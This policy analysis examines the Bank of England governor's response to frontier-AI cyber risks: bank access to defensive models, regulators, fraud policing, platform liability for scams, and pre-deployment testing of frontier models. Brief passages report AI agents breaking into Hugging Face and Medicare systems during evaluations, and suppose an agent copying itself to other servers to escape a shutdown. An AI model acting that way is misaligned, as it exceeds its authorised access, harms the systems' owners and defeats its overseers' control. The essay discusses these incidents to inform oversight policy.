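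Because of the delay, British banks lost part of the head start that Anthropic had wanted defenders to have. The practical loss may have been small. If the firms in the FCA's review are right, a bank with a slightly weaker model and a good team for fixing flaws would have gained more than one with Mythos and a long queue of unfixed flaws. The banks' dependence on the US is more troubling, since a decision in Washington could delay or interrupt their access to their best defensive tool.

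### Too slow, too weak or too demanding?

In January 2026, before Mythos existed, the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury of moving too slowly by waiting to see how AI developed in financial services. It wanted AI-specific stress tests, and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents the FCA's later review of AI in retail finance as following this criticism.

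Bailey replied in July that the Bank had responded "swiftly and comprehensively" since the release of Mythos. He has a good case on the immediate response, because the joint statement, the industry guidance and the forum all followed within about three months. The committee has a stronger case on suppliers, because the law allowed designations from 1 January 2025 and the first took effect more than 18 months later. The Treasury had told the committee in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year, so it did beat its own target. Hillier welcomed the designations and said her committee would now watch how the regulators use their powers.

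The Daily Mail accused the Bank in its article of having unsophisticated defences. This would matter a great deal if true, because the Bank runs the system British banks use to settle payments with each other. In the letter he published in response, Bailey agreed with Axiotes about the seriousness of frontier AI but called the claim about the Bank wrong, "unfounded and dangerous". He said the Bank had the right investment, expertise and capabilities, and that for obvious security reasons it did not discuss its defences in detail.

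Bailey could hardly have said more without helping attackers, but his answer leaves the public with one man's word against another's. He knows far more about the Bank's defences than any newspaper contributor, but he also has every reason to say they are good. An independent body could test them and report in confidence to Hillier's committee, which would reassure the public more than a letter can.

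Smaller firms complain that they face the same attackers with much less money and fewer staff. Official help has gone disproportionately to the largest firms. The recovery practices of October 2025 came mostly from large firms, and the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* describes a forum open only to systemically important institutions.

The regulators have several answers to this. They have imposed no new requirements, the FCA wrote its September review particularly for small and medium-sized firms, and the forum publishes its main findings for everyone. Bailey also told Hillier that the Bank had "actively engaged" with firms outside the systemic group. These measures give small firms more information but no more engineers. The cheapest effective help might come from their suppliers, because a small firm that buys all its software needs prompt, reliable patches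 more than a frontier model.

### How Europe and America differ

The European Central Bank has been more prescriptive. In early July it gave eurozone banks four months to draw up plans against AI-enabled cyber threats. Asked whether he would set a similar deadline, Bailey said that the ECB was sensible to highlight the issue, but that the Bank of England preferred to meet the banks and solve the problem with them, without issuing "edicts". The EU has also gone further on suppliers, designating 19 technology companies under its Digital Operational Resilience Act in November 2025, while the UK has so far designated four.

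In the United States, the White House acted mainly through federal agencies and AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) calls the June 2026 order light-touch. The order told agencies to strengthen the security of government systems and critical infrastructure, partly through a clearinghouse for AI cyber security. It also told them to design a voluntary scheme under which developers talk to the government before releasing a model. These measures are closer to what Bailey wants from governments than to what he asks of banks.

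Bailey's method has an advantage when the threat changes every few months, because security staff who talk weekly can share a newly found flaw long before anyone could write a rule about it. The ECB's method is easier to check. Its deadline fell in early November, so its supervisors should by now have a written plan from every bank and be able to see which banks are weakest. A plan gives supervisors something to hold a bank to, although it doesn't fix any flaws itself. The Bank of England could ask for plans too and still keep its meetings.

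## What does Bailey want police, platforms and governments to do?

Bailey wants police to build up their specialists in fraud and cyber crime, online platforms to take responsibility for the scams they carry, and governments to test frontier models before developers release them. He has no power to order any of this. His case against the platforms is probably the strongest, because they can stop many scams early and have no general duty to repay victims. Testing could matter more in the long run, but Britain can't make it work alone.

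### A national fraud force in one square mile

The City of London Police covers about one square mile, where 678,000 people work and few live. It has also been the national lead force for fraud since 2008. Victims in England, Wales and Northern Ireland can use its Report Fraud service online or by telephone. Analysts look for links between the reports and pass promising cases to the force best placed to investigate. The City force takes on some of the largest cases itself.

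The service is central because fraudsters defraud people across the country. If a gang takes £500 from each of 1,000 people, forty-odd local forces each see a couple of dozen small thefts and have little reason to assign a detective, while someone who reads all the reports together can see that one gang took £500,000. AI strengthens this argument because chatbots let a gang target more people in more places. Investigators also need skills that a general detective rarely uses, such as following cryptocurrency through thousands of wallets or interpreting the traces an AI agent left behind. This is the best case for Bailey's advice to "double down on expertise and specialism".

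The force has an unusually rich backer in the City of London Corporation, the district's local authority. The Corporation gave £13.2 million towards developing and launching Report Fraud, and promised £2.5 million a year towards running it. It also supports the force's local and national work with about £37 million a year, including free accommodation. It is spending £600 million on a site at Salisbury Square, due to open in 2027, with a new police headquarters and 18 courts for economic crime.

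Money and buildings do not guarantee results. The Corporation says the force's success rate is well above the national average, but this seems to describe crime within the Square Mile, not fraud against victims elsewhere in the country. In 2022 the House of Commons Justice Committee found that fraud made up about 40% of crime but received 2% of police funding. Jarvis told the 2025 dinner that 400 new specialist investigators had since joined a National Fraud Squad.

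That is one new investigator for every 10,500 of the officially estimated 4.2 million frauds a year. The ratio overstates the load, because most victims never report and other officers investigate fraud too. But no plausible amount of recruitment would let the police investigate most frauds individually.

Many fraudsters also live abroad, where British police cannot arrest them. Jarvis said that the Crime and Policing Bill would let officers suspend internet addresses and domain names used for serious crime. That could close a fake investment site even when its owner is abroad, but the owner can open another, and AI makes the site easier to copy. Specialist police therefore look more useful against the biggest gangs and the people who launder their money than for reducing the overall volume of fraud.

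### Does it matter which force has the specialists?

City AM wrote that Bailey's speech "appeared to throw his weight behind" the City of London Police. His apparent support was topical because the government's police reform White Paper of January 2026 had proposed a National Police Service that would absorb the National Crime Agency (NCA).

The NCA already leads the wider response to economic crime, including serious and organised fraud, while the City force leads the policing response to fraud. Moving the NCA into a much larger national body raises the question of why a small London force should continue to lead on policing fraud.

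Tijs Broeke, who chairs the force's authority, and its commissioner, Pete O'Doherty, responded on the day the White Paper appeared. They supported the government's ambition and welcomed its recognition of the force's "unique expertise", but wanted the plans to reflect its national role. They also noted that moving the NCA would bring no "immediate change" to how police deal with fraud, though that wording does not rule out a later transfer.

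There is a reasonable case for leaving the role where it is. The force knows the banks, Report Fraud is new, and reorganising the people who run it would take time when Bailey thinks the threat is growing quickly. The Corporation might also be less generous to an organisation it does not oversee. Inside a national service, fraud would have to compete with terrorism and gun crime for attention, and police chiefs have tended to put fraud last.

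On the other hand, criminals operate across the division between the two bodies. The same launderers can serve a ransomware gang and a romance scammer, and investigators should find it easier to connect the two cases if they share one intelligence system and one chain of command. A national service could also send staff where they are needed without negotiating with dozens of chief constables.

Bailey's quoted words do not show which side he is on. City AM's reading is natural, because he praised "this dedicated resource and expertise" in front of the people who run it, but someone who wanted a specialist fraud command inside the National Police Service could have said the same.

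The City force still had its national role when he spoke. The wider reform was far from finished in November, when Sir Mark Rowley, head of London's much larger Metropolitan Police, was still arguing for it. He thought British policing risked falling behind modern crime, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Commissioner to warn policing is heading for failure without biggest overhaul* (2026). Parliament would have to legislate to abolish the NCA, which it created by statute. The number of trained investigators and a protected budget probably matter more to fraud victims than which organisation employs the investigators.

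### Who pays when a platform carries the scam?

On 14 October, at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, Bailey complained that there was "no real liability" for what appears on social media platforms, which therefore carry "the good, the bad and the incredibly ugly", along with material that is "downright criminal". He contrasted them with newspapers, which are legally responsible for what they publish. Koopman also quotes him saying that "this cannot be done by finance alone".

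He has a good point about who bears the cost. Since October 2024, British banks have had to repay most individuals who lose money to authorised push payment (APP) fraud through a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has five working days to pay, then recovers half from the bank that received the money. It can deduct an excess of up to £100 or refuse to repay a customer who was grossly negligent, but it can do neither if the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

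Suppose a man sees a fake investment advert on social media and sends the fraudster £10,000. His bank repays him £9,900 and recovers £4,950 from the fraudster's bank. The victim has lost £100 and each bank has lost £4,950. The platform has lost nothing, and has made a small profit if the fraudster paid for the advert. On a loss of £100,000, the victim would lose at least £15,000 because of the £85,000 cap on reimbursement.

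The rules also miss a lot of investment fraud. They do not cover transfers abroad, or money that a victim moves to a cryptocurrency account in their own name and then sends to the criminal.

Splitting the cost of reimbursement gives both banks a reason to stop the payment. The receiving bank used to have much less reason to check who opened its accounts. But the victim may have been reading fake profit figures for weeks before either bank sees any sign of fraud. UK Finance says that two thirds of APP cases start online, so online platforms have an important chance to prevent them, but they pay nothing when they fail to do so.

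### What the Online Safety Act already requires

Bailey's phrase "no real liability" is too strong if he meant that platforms have no legal duties. Jarvis told the 2025 dinner that the Online Safety Act was in force and held technology companies accountable. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk that criminals will use their services for fraud, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content quickly once they know about it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

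Jarvis's description was too generous, however. The part of the Act most relevant to the scams that used Bailey's face is a separate duty on the largest services to keep fraudulent paid adverts away from their users. Ofcom must first list the services the duty covers and write a code of practice. In 2025 Ofcom expected to publish the list in July 2026, a year later than planned, so the duty was probably not yet working when Bailey spoke in Bangkok.

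The Act also lets Ofcom fine a platform for having poor controls, but the fine does not go to the person who lost £10,000 or to the banks that repaid it. A newspaper differs because an editor chooses what to print and someone it defames can sue. Bailey is therefore broadly right about compensation, but wrong if he meant regulation.

The comparison with newspapers is weakest for ordinary posts. A paper publishes perhaps a few hundred items a day after somebody has read them, while a large platform carries many millions that nobody at the company has seen. If the platform were liable for every post, it would remove anything doubtful, including honest complaints about banks and posts advertising small firms with unfamiliar names. The comparison is stronger for paid adverts, because the platform takes money for them and can check who the customer is before they run.

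Google has shown that such checks are practical. Since 2021 it has required firms advertising financial services in Britain to show that the Financial Conduct Authority has authorised them, or that they do not need authorisation. Criminals can get around this by disguising investment adverts as something else. A check that applies only to financial adverts could easily have missed the fake images of Bailey fighting Nigel Farage. Verifying every advertiser would catch more of these adverts, but would also put some burden on honest businesses.

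### How the platforms answer

The platforms say they already spend heavily on removing scams and that banks should share more information with them. Twelve technology companies, including Meta, Google and X, signed a voluntary charter with the British government in 2023, promising to verify new advertisers and remove fraudulent material quickly. In 2024 the payments company Revolut said Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, should help repay victims. Meta pointed to an arrangement under which banks tell it about scams, and said an early trial had helped it take down about 20,000 accounts.

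This has some merit, because a platform doesn't see the payment and may not know that an account selling concert tickets is fraudulent until a bank tells it. UK Finance's trial with a large platform supports both sides, because sharing the banks' intelligence helped, but the platform had also been missing adverts it was able to find.

The platforms' incentives are the bigger problem. In November 2025, Reuters reported, citing internal documents, that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad, and said the documents gave a selective view. Even if the true share was a fraction of that, a company that earns money from scam adverts and does not pay for the losses has less reason to look hard for scams than a bank does.

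European negotiators reached a provisional compromise in November 2025. Banks would still repay the victim, but could reclaim the money from a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Platforms would therefore not have to guess which of millions of posts are fraudulent. The rule would do less about an advert that runs for six hours and disappears before anybody reports it, as cheap AI-generated adverts are likely to do. For paid adverts, Britain could reasonably go further and make the platform share the loss whenever it had not verified the advertiser.

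An objection to any such scheme is that customers and banks may take less care if somebody else always pays. The existing rules deal with this by leaving some of the cost with those who can prevent the fraud, and there is no obvious reason to exempt the platform.

### Testing, and a "kill switch" Bailey may not have asked for

Bailey had argued for testing frontier models in an article on the Bank's website on 30 September, two weeks before Bangkok. He wrote that the most advanced models were improving themselves through "recursive learning". Without an effective way to intervene, he said, this "resembles a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". A picture caption in Lyon's City AM report referred to AI "now controlling itself", omitting Bailey's condition about the lack of an effective way to intervene.

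Ingham (2026) reports in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* that Bailey called rigorous testing, before and after deployment, "a sensible starting point". The testing was meant to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought a formal regulatory framework might emerge over time but was not the right place to start.

The phrase "kill switch" comes from the headline of Popowicz (2026), *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, in the trade journal Central Banking. It is a defensible summary of "intervention", but it suggests a single button, and how well that would work depends on where the model is running. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it would struggle to stop an agent that had copied itself to somebody else's, and nobody can switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

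Switching off a model would also expose any bank that relied on it for cyber defence, as the interruption to Mythos 5 could have done. Any power to stop a model therefore needs to come with a plan for the firms that depend on it.

Bailey returned to the subject on 9 November in a lecture at the University of Zurich, listed in the Bank of England's *Speeches* as "Central Bank independence in today's world". According to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability*, he again asked for more testing before and after release. He also wanted better reporting, monitoring and investigation when something goes wrong, and thought tests might show that people need more ways to intervene.

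Bailey's lecture also made a case closer to a central banker's usual business. He said that "AI will succeed as a tool of humans" and that public confidence depends on people being able to step in reliably. If the public lost trust in AI, the value of AI companies could fall, which he counts as a risk to financial stability even before any cyber attack. On this view, testing protects investors as well as potential victims. The argument is sensible, though it would also justify tests that reassure people without finding much.

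### Why incident reporting may matter as much

A test before public release can come too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only at launch would not have prevented the break-in. Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. A useful testing scheme would have to start earlier, probably when a company first gives a model tools and network access.

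Reporting would help with the incidents that testing misses. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in, which is a good argument for reporting. The reporting rules that British financial firms must follow from March 2027 won't require an AI developer to disclose that its agent caused an incident.

People usually take aviation as the model, since airlines report near misses and investigators publish what they learn. It is less certain that this would work for AI. A full account of how an agent escaped its test could help someone repeat the escape, so some reports would have to go first to governments and the firms at risk.

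### What can AISI require?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot require a developer to do anything. Companies let it test their models voluntarily and decide what to do with the results. Its findings on GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to strengthen the model's filters, but OpenAI released the model even though AISI had been unable to confirm that the final filters worked. A regulator with legal powers could have required further testing.

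Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Britain still depended on goodwill in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

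The security argument has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in American government systems, officials would want to fix them before more people, even friendly ones, have the model. But Washington was not AISI's only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported on 25 September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

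Bailey's article appeared five days after those reports. In it he called for rigorous testing before release, while Britain's own testers could not count on getting access to the leading American models.

The White House reversed its position within about three weeks. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph, developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. The reversal did not require them to give access, so a company could still decline for its own reasons, and a future administration could make the same request again.

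The American government has more leverage over developers, but it isn't always clear how it uses that leverage. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI rules, wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" based on unspecified criteria. If that is right, the United States already had something like a licensing system, but without published standards that developers could prepare for or allies could rely on.

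### What ministers have proposed

British ministers moved closer to Bailey's position in October. *AI minister warns tech giants cannot be trusted to police themselves* (Koopman, 2026) previewed a speech by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who had recently joined the cabinet. Narayan wanted the leading developers to do more to identify risks, report incidents and strengthen safeguards. He also planned further measures to improve Britain's cyber defences and wanted the country to build more of its own AI.

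Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the UK government was preparing to push for tougher security measures and international regulation. He called the restored access a big win for Britain but expected a fight to follow. A fight does seem likely, because an international rule would require Washington to give up some of the discretion it had just used.

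The important choice is whether to make Narayan's requests legal duties. The company most likely to hide something can ignore a request, and one that already reports incidents gives up little by promising to continue. Building British models would give AISI models it could test without asking the US government. But it would help with Bailey's problem only if those models were among the most capable in the world, or if British banks could use them for defence when American ones were unavailable.

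The forum post *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* describes a possible compulsory scheme. The largest developers would have to meet a defined safety standard, and an independent body would audit each model against it. A regulator could block a model that failed, and developers would report incidents after release. Bailey wants the testing and the reporting, but he has been much vaguer about the harder parts, the standard and the power to block. Testing without that power may still embarrass a developer into fixing something, but it is weak protection against a company rushing to release a model.

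In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball starts from a similar concern, that the public relies mainly on faith in the leading laboratories, but he opposes mandatory standards for now. He doubts that policymakers could design them well and expects advanced AI to change what is possible. AISI's experience gives his view some support. The institute has had to keep replacing its cyber tests as models became too capable for them, so a pass mark written into law in early 2026 would have been out of date by summer.

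This is a good argument against fixing a score in legislation, but a weaker one against a law that requires developers to give testers access and lets the testers choose the tests. AISI could then change its tests every month while the developers' duty to cooperate stayed the same.

### Would testing leave countries poorer or less safe?

A week after Bailey's dinner speech, Tony Blair, the former prime minister, warned governments not to give in to a growing "techlash". According to Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, a report by Blair's institute argued that countries that failed to absorb earlier technologies fell behind and stayed behind, so slowing AI adoption could leave a country poorer and less secure.

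Blair and Bailey disagree less than it first appears, and mostly about which mistakes with AI worry them more. Blair's warning is mainly about how quickly governments and businesses use AI, while Bailey's proposal is about what developers do before selling it. The same report also calls for a much bigger system of independent testing. Bailey thinks AI's economic benefits could be "immense", and said in Zurich that AI investment was already helping the British economy.

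Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, is closer to an opponent. He said in September that developers should move "as fast as we can" without compromising safety. The disagreement is therefore about what counts as compromising safety. Huang has a financial interest in speed, because Nvidia sells the chips that developers need to go faster.

A more awkward objection, from defenders, is that ordinary security teams can't use a model while a government is testing it. More than 100 banks, technology firms and other companies said in a public letter, reported by SiliconANGLE, that they expected many more hacking campaigns that use AI, and urged organisations to give their technology teams AI security tools. Bailey himself has written that frontier AI offers "significant opportunities to strengthen cyber defence".

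How much a testing delay would hurt defenders depends on how quickly criminals catch up. In July, the Bank estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a test that delayed a closed model by six weeks would leave most defenders two and a half to six and a half months with it before criminals could download an equally capable one. Losing six weeks would be serious if the gap were only four months.

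A government could spare defenders much of the delay by letting vetted ones use the model while testing continues. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview worked roughly this way. But someone has to choose the defenders, and British banks spent the spring waiting for access that JPMorganChase already had. If governments want releases to wait for testing, they should agree in advance which foreign banks, hospitals and power companies get early access.

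### Anthropic's pause in November

The AI developer Anthropic has since gone further than Bailey asked. On 30 November, Dario Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. He also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model.

The pause addresses a real weakness, because only filters stop ordinary customers from using a powerful model's hacking skills. It covers only the general release of new models, so customers keep the ones they have, and companies can still grant restricted access, as Anthropic has done for selected defenders. Keeping a model inside the company reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but does not stop agents from misbehaving during internal work.

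Amodei's decision is some evidence that a developer will give up sales for safety even when no law requires it, which weakens the claim that companies will always release whatever they build. OpenAI had also pulled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after the model fell short on safety, according to Business Matters, the magazine that published Ingham's article.

They don't show that voluntary restraint is enough. Anthropic decides for itself when its filters are good enough, and its rivals can keep releasing models in the meantime. In April, ARI had made this point about the restrictions on Mythos, which it found commendable but not "a governance scheme". It was also sceptical that rules for individual developers would be enough. A developer can write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough to release, but this doesn't stop research from spreading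 and letting somebody else build an equivalent model.

The time gained may also be short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which suggests that one company can do little to slow the industry by itself. The estimate does not cover the pause in releases, which could keep a particular model from criminals for longer.

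### A test in London and a download from abroad

Open-weight models are the hardest problem for every version of Bailey's plan. If Parliament made testing compulsory for any model on sale in Britain, a criminal could still download one that a foreign company had published for free. Such a rule would probably have made little difference to the South Korean break-ins, where the attacker apparently had access to Chinese models.

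National testing would still do some good. Within days of a new open-weight model's release, AISI could tell banks what the model can do, so they know which attacks to expect. AISI wouldn't need anyone's permission to do this. But testing after release can't keep the model away from anyone. To do that, the tests have to happen before publication, in the country where the developer works.

In his July letter to the Daily Mail, Bailey called for countries to coordinate testing of frontier AI models before wider deployment, since no country can seal itself off. He made the same point to finance ministers in his August letter to the G20. *New AI models pose risk to global financial system* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that he also noted in that letter that many jurisdictions have no protocols for releasing such models.

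The G20 is a reasonable place to ask for this, because China is a member and Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. China's government could require tests before publication, but it would have to be willing to slow companies that are gaining customers abroad because their models are free to download. American officials would also have to trust the results. Bailey writes to finance ministers, who do not usually control AI policy in China or the United States.
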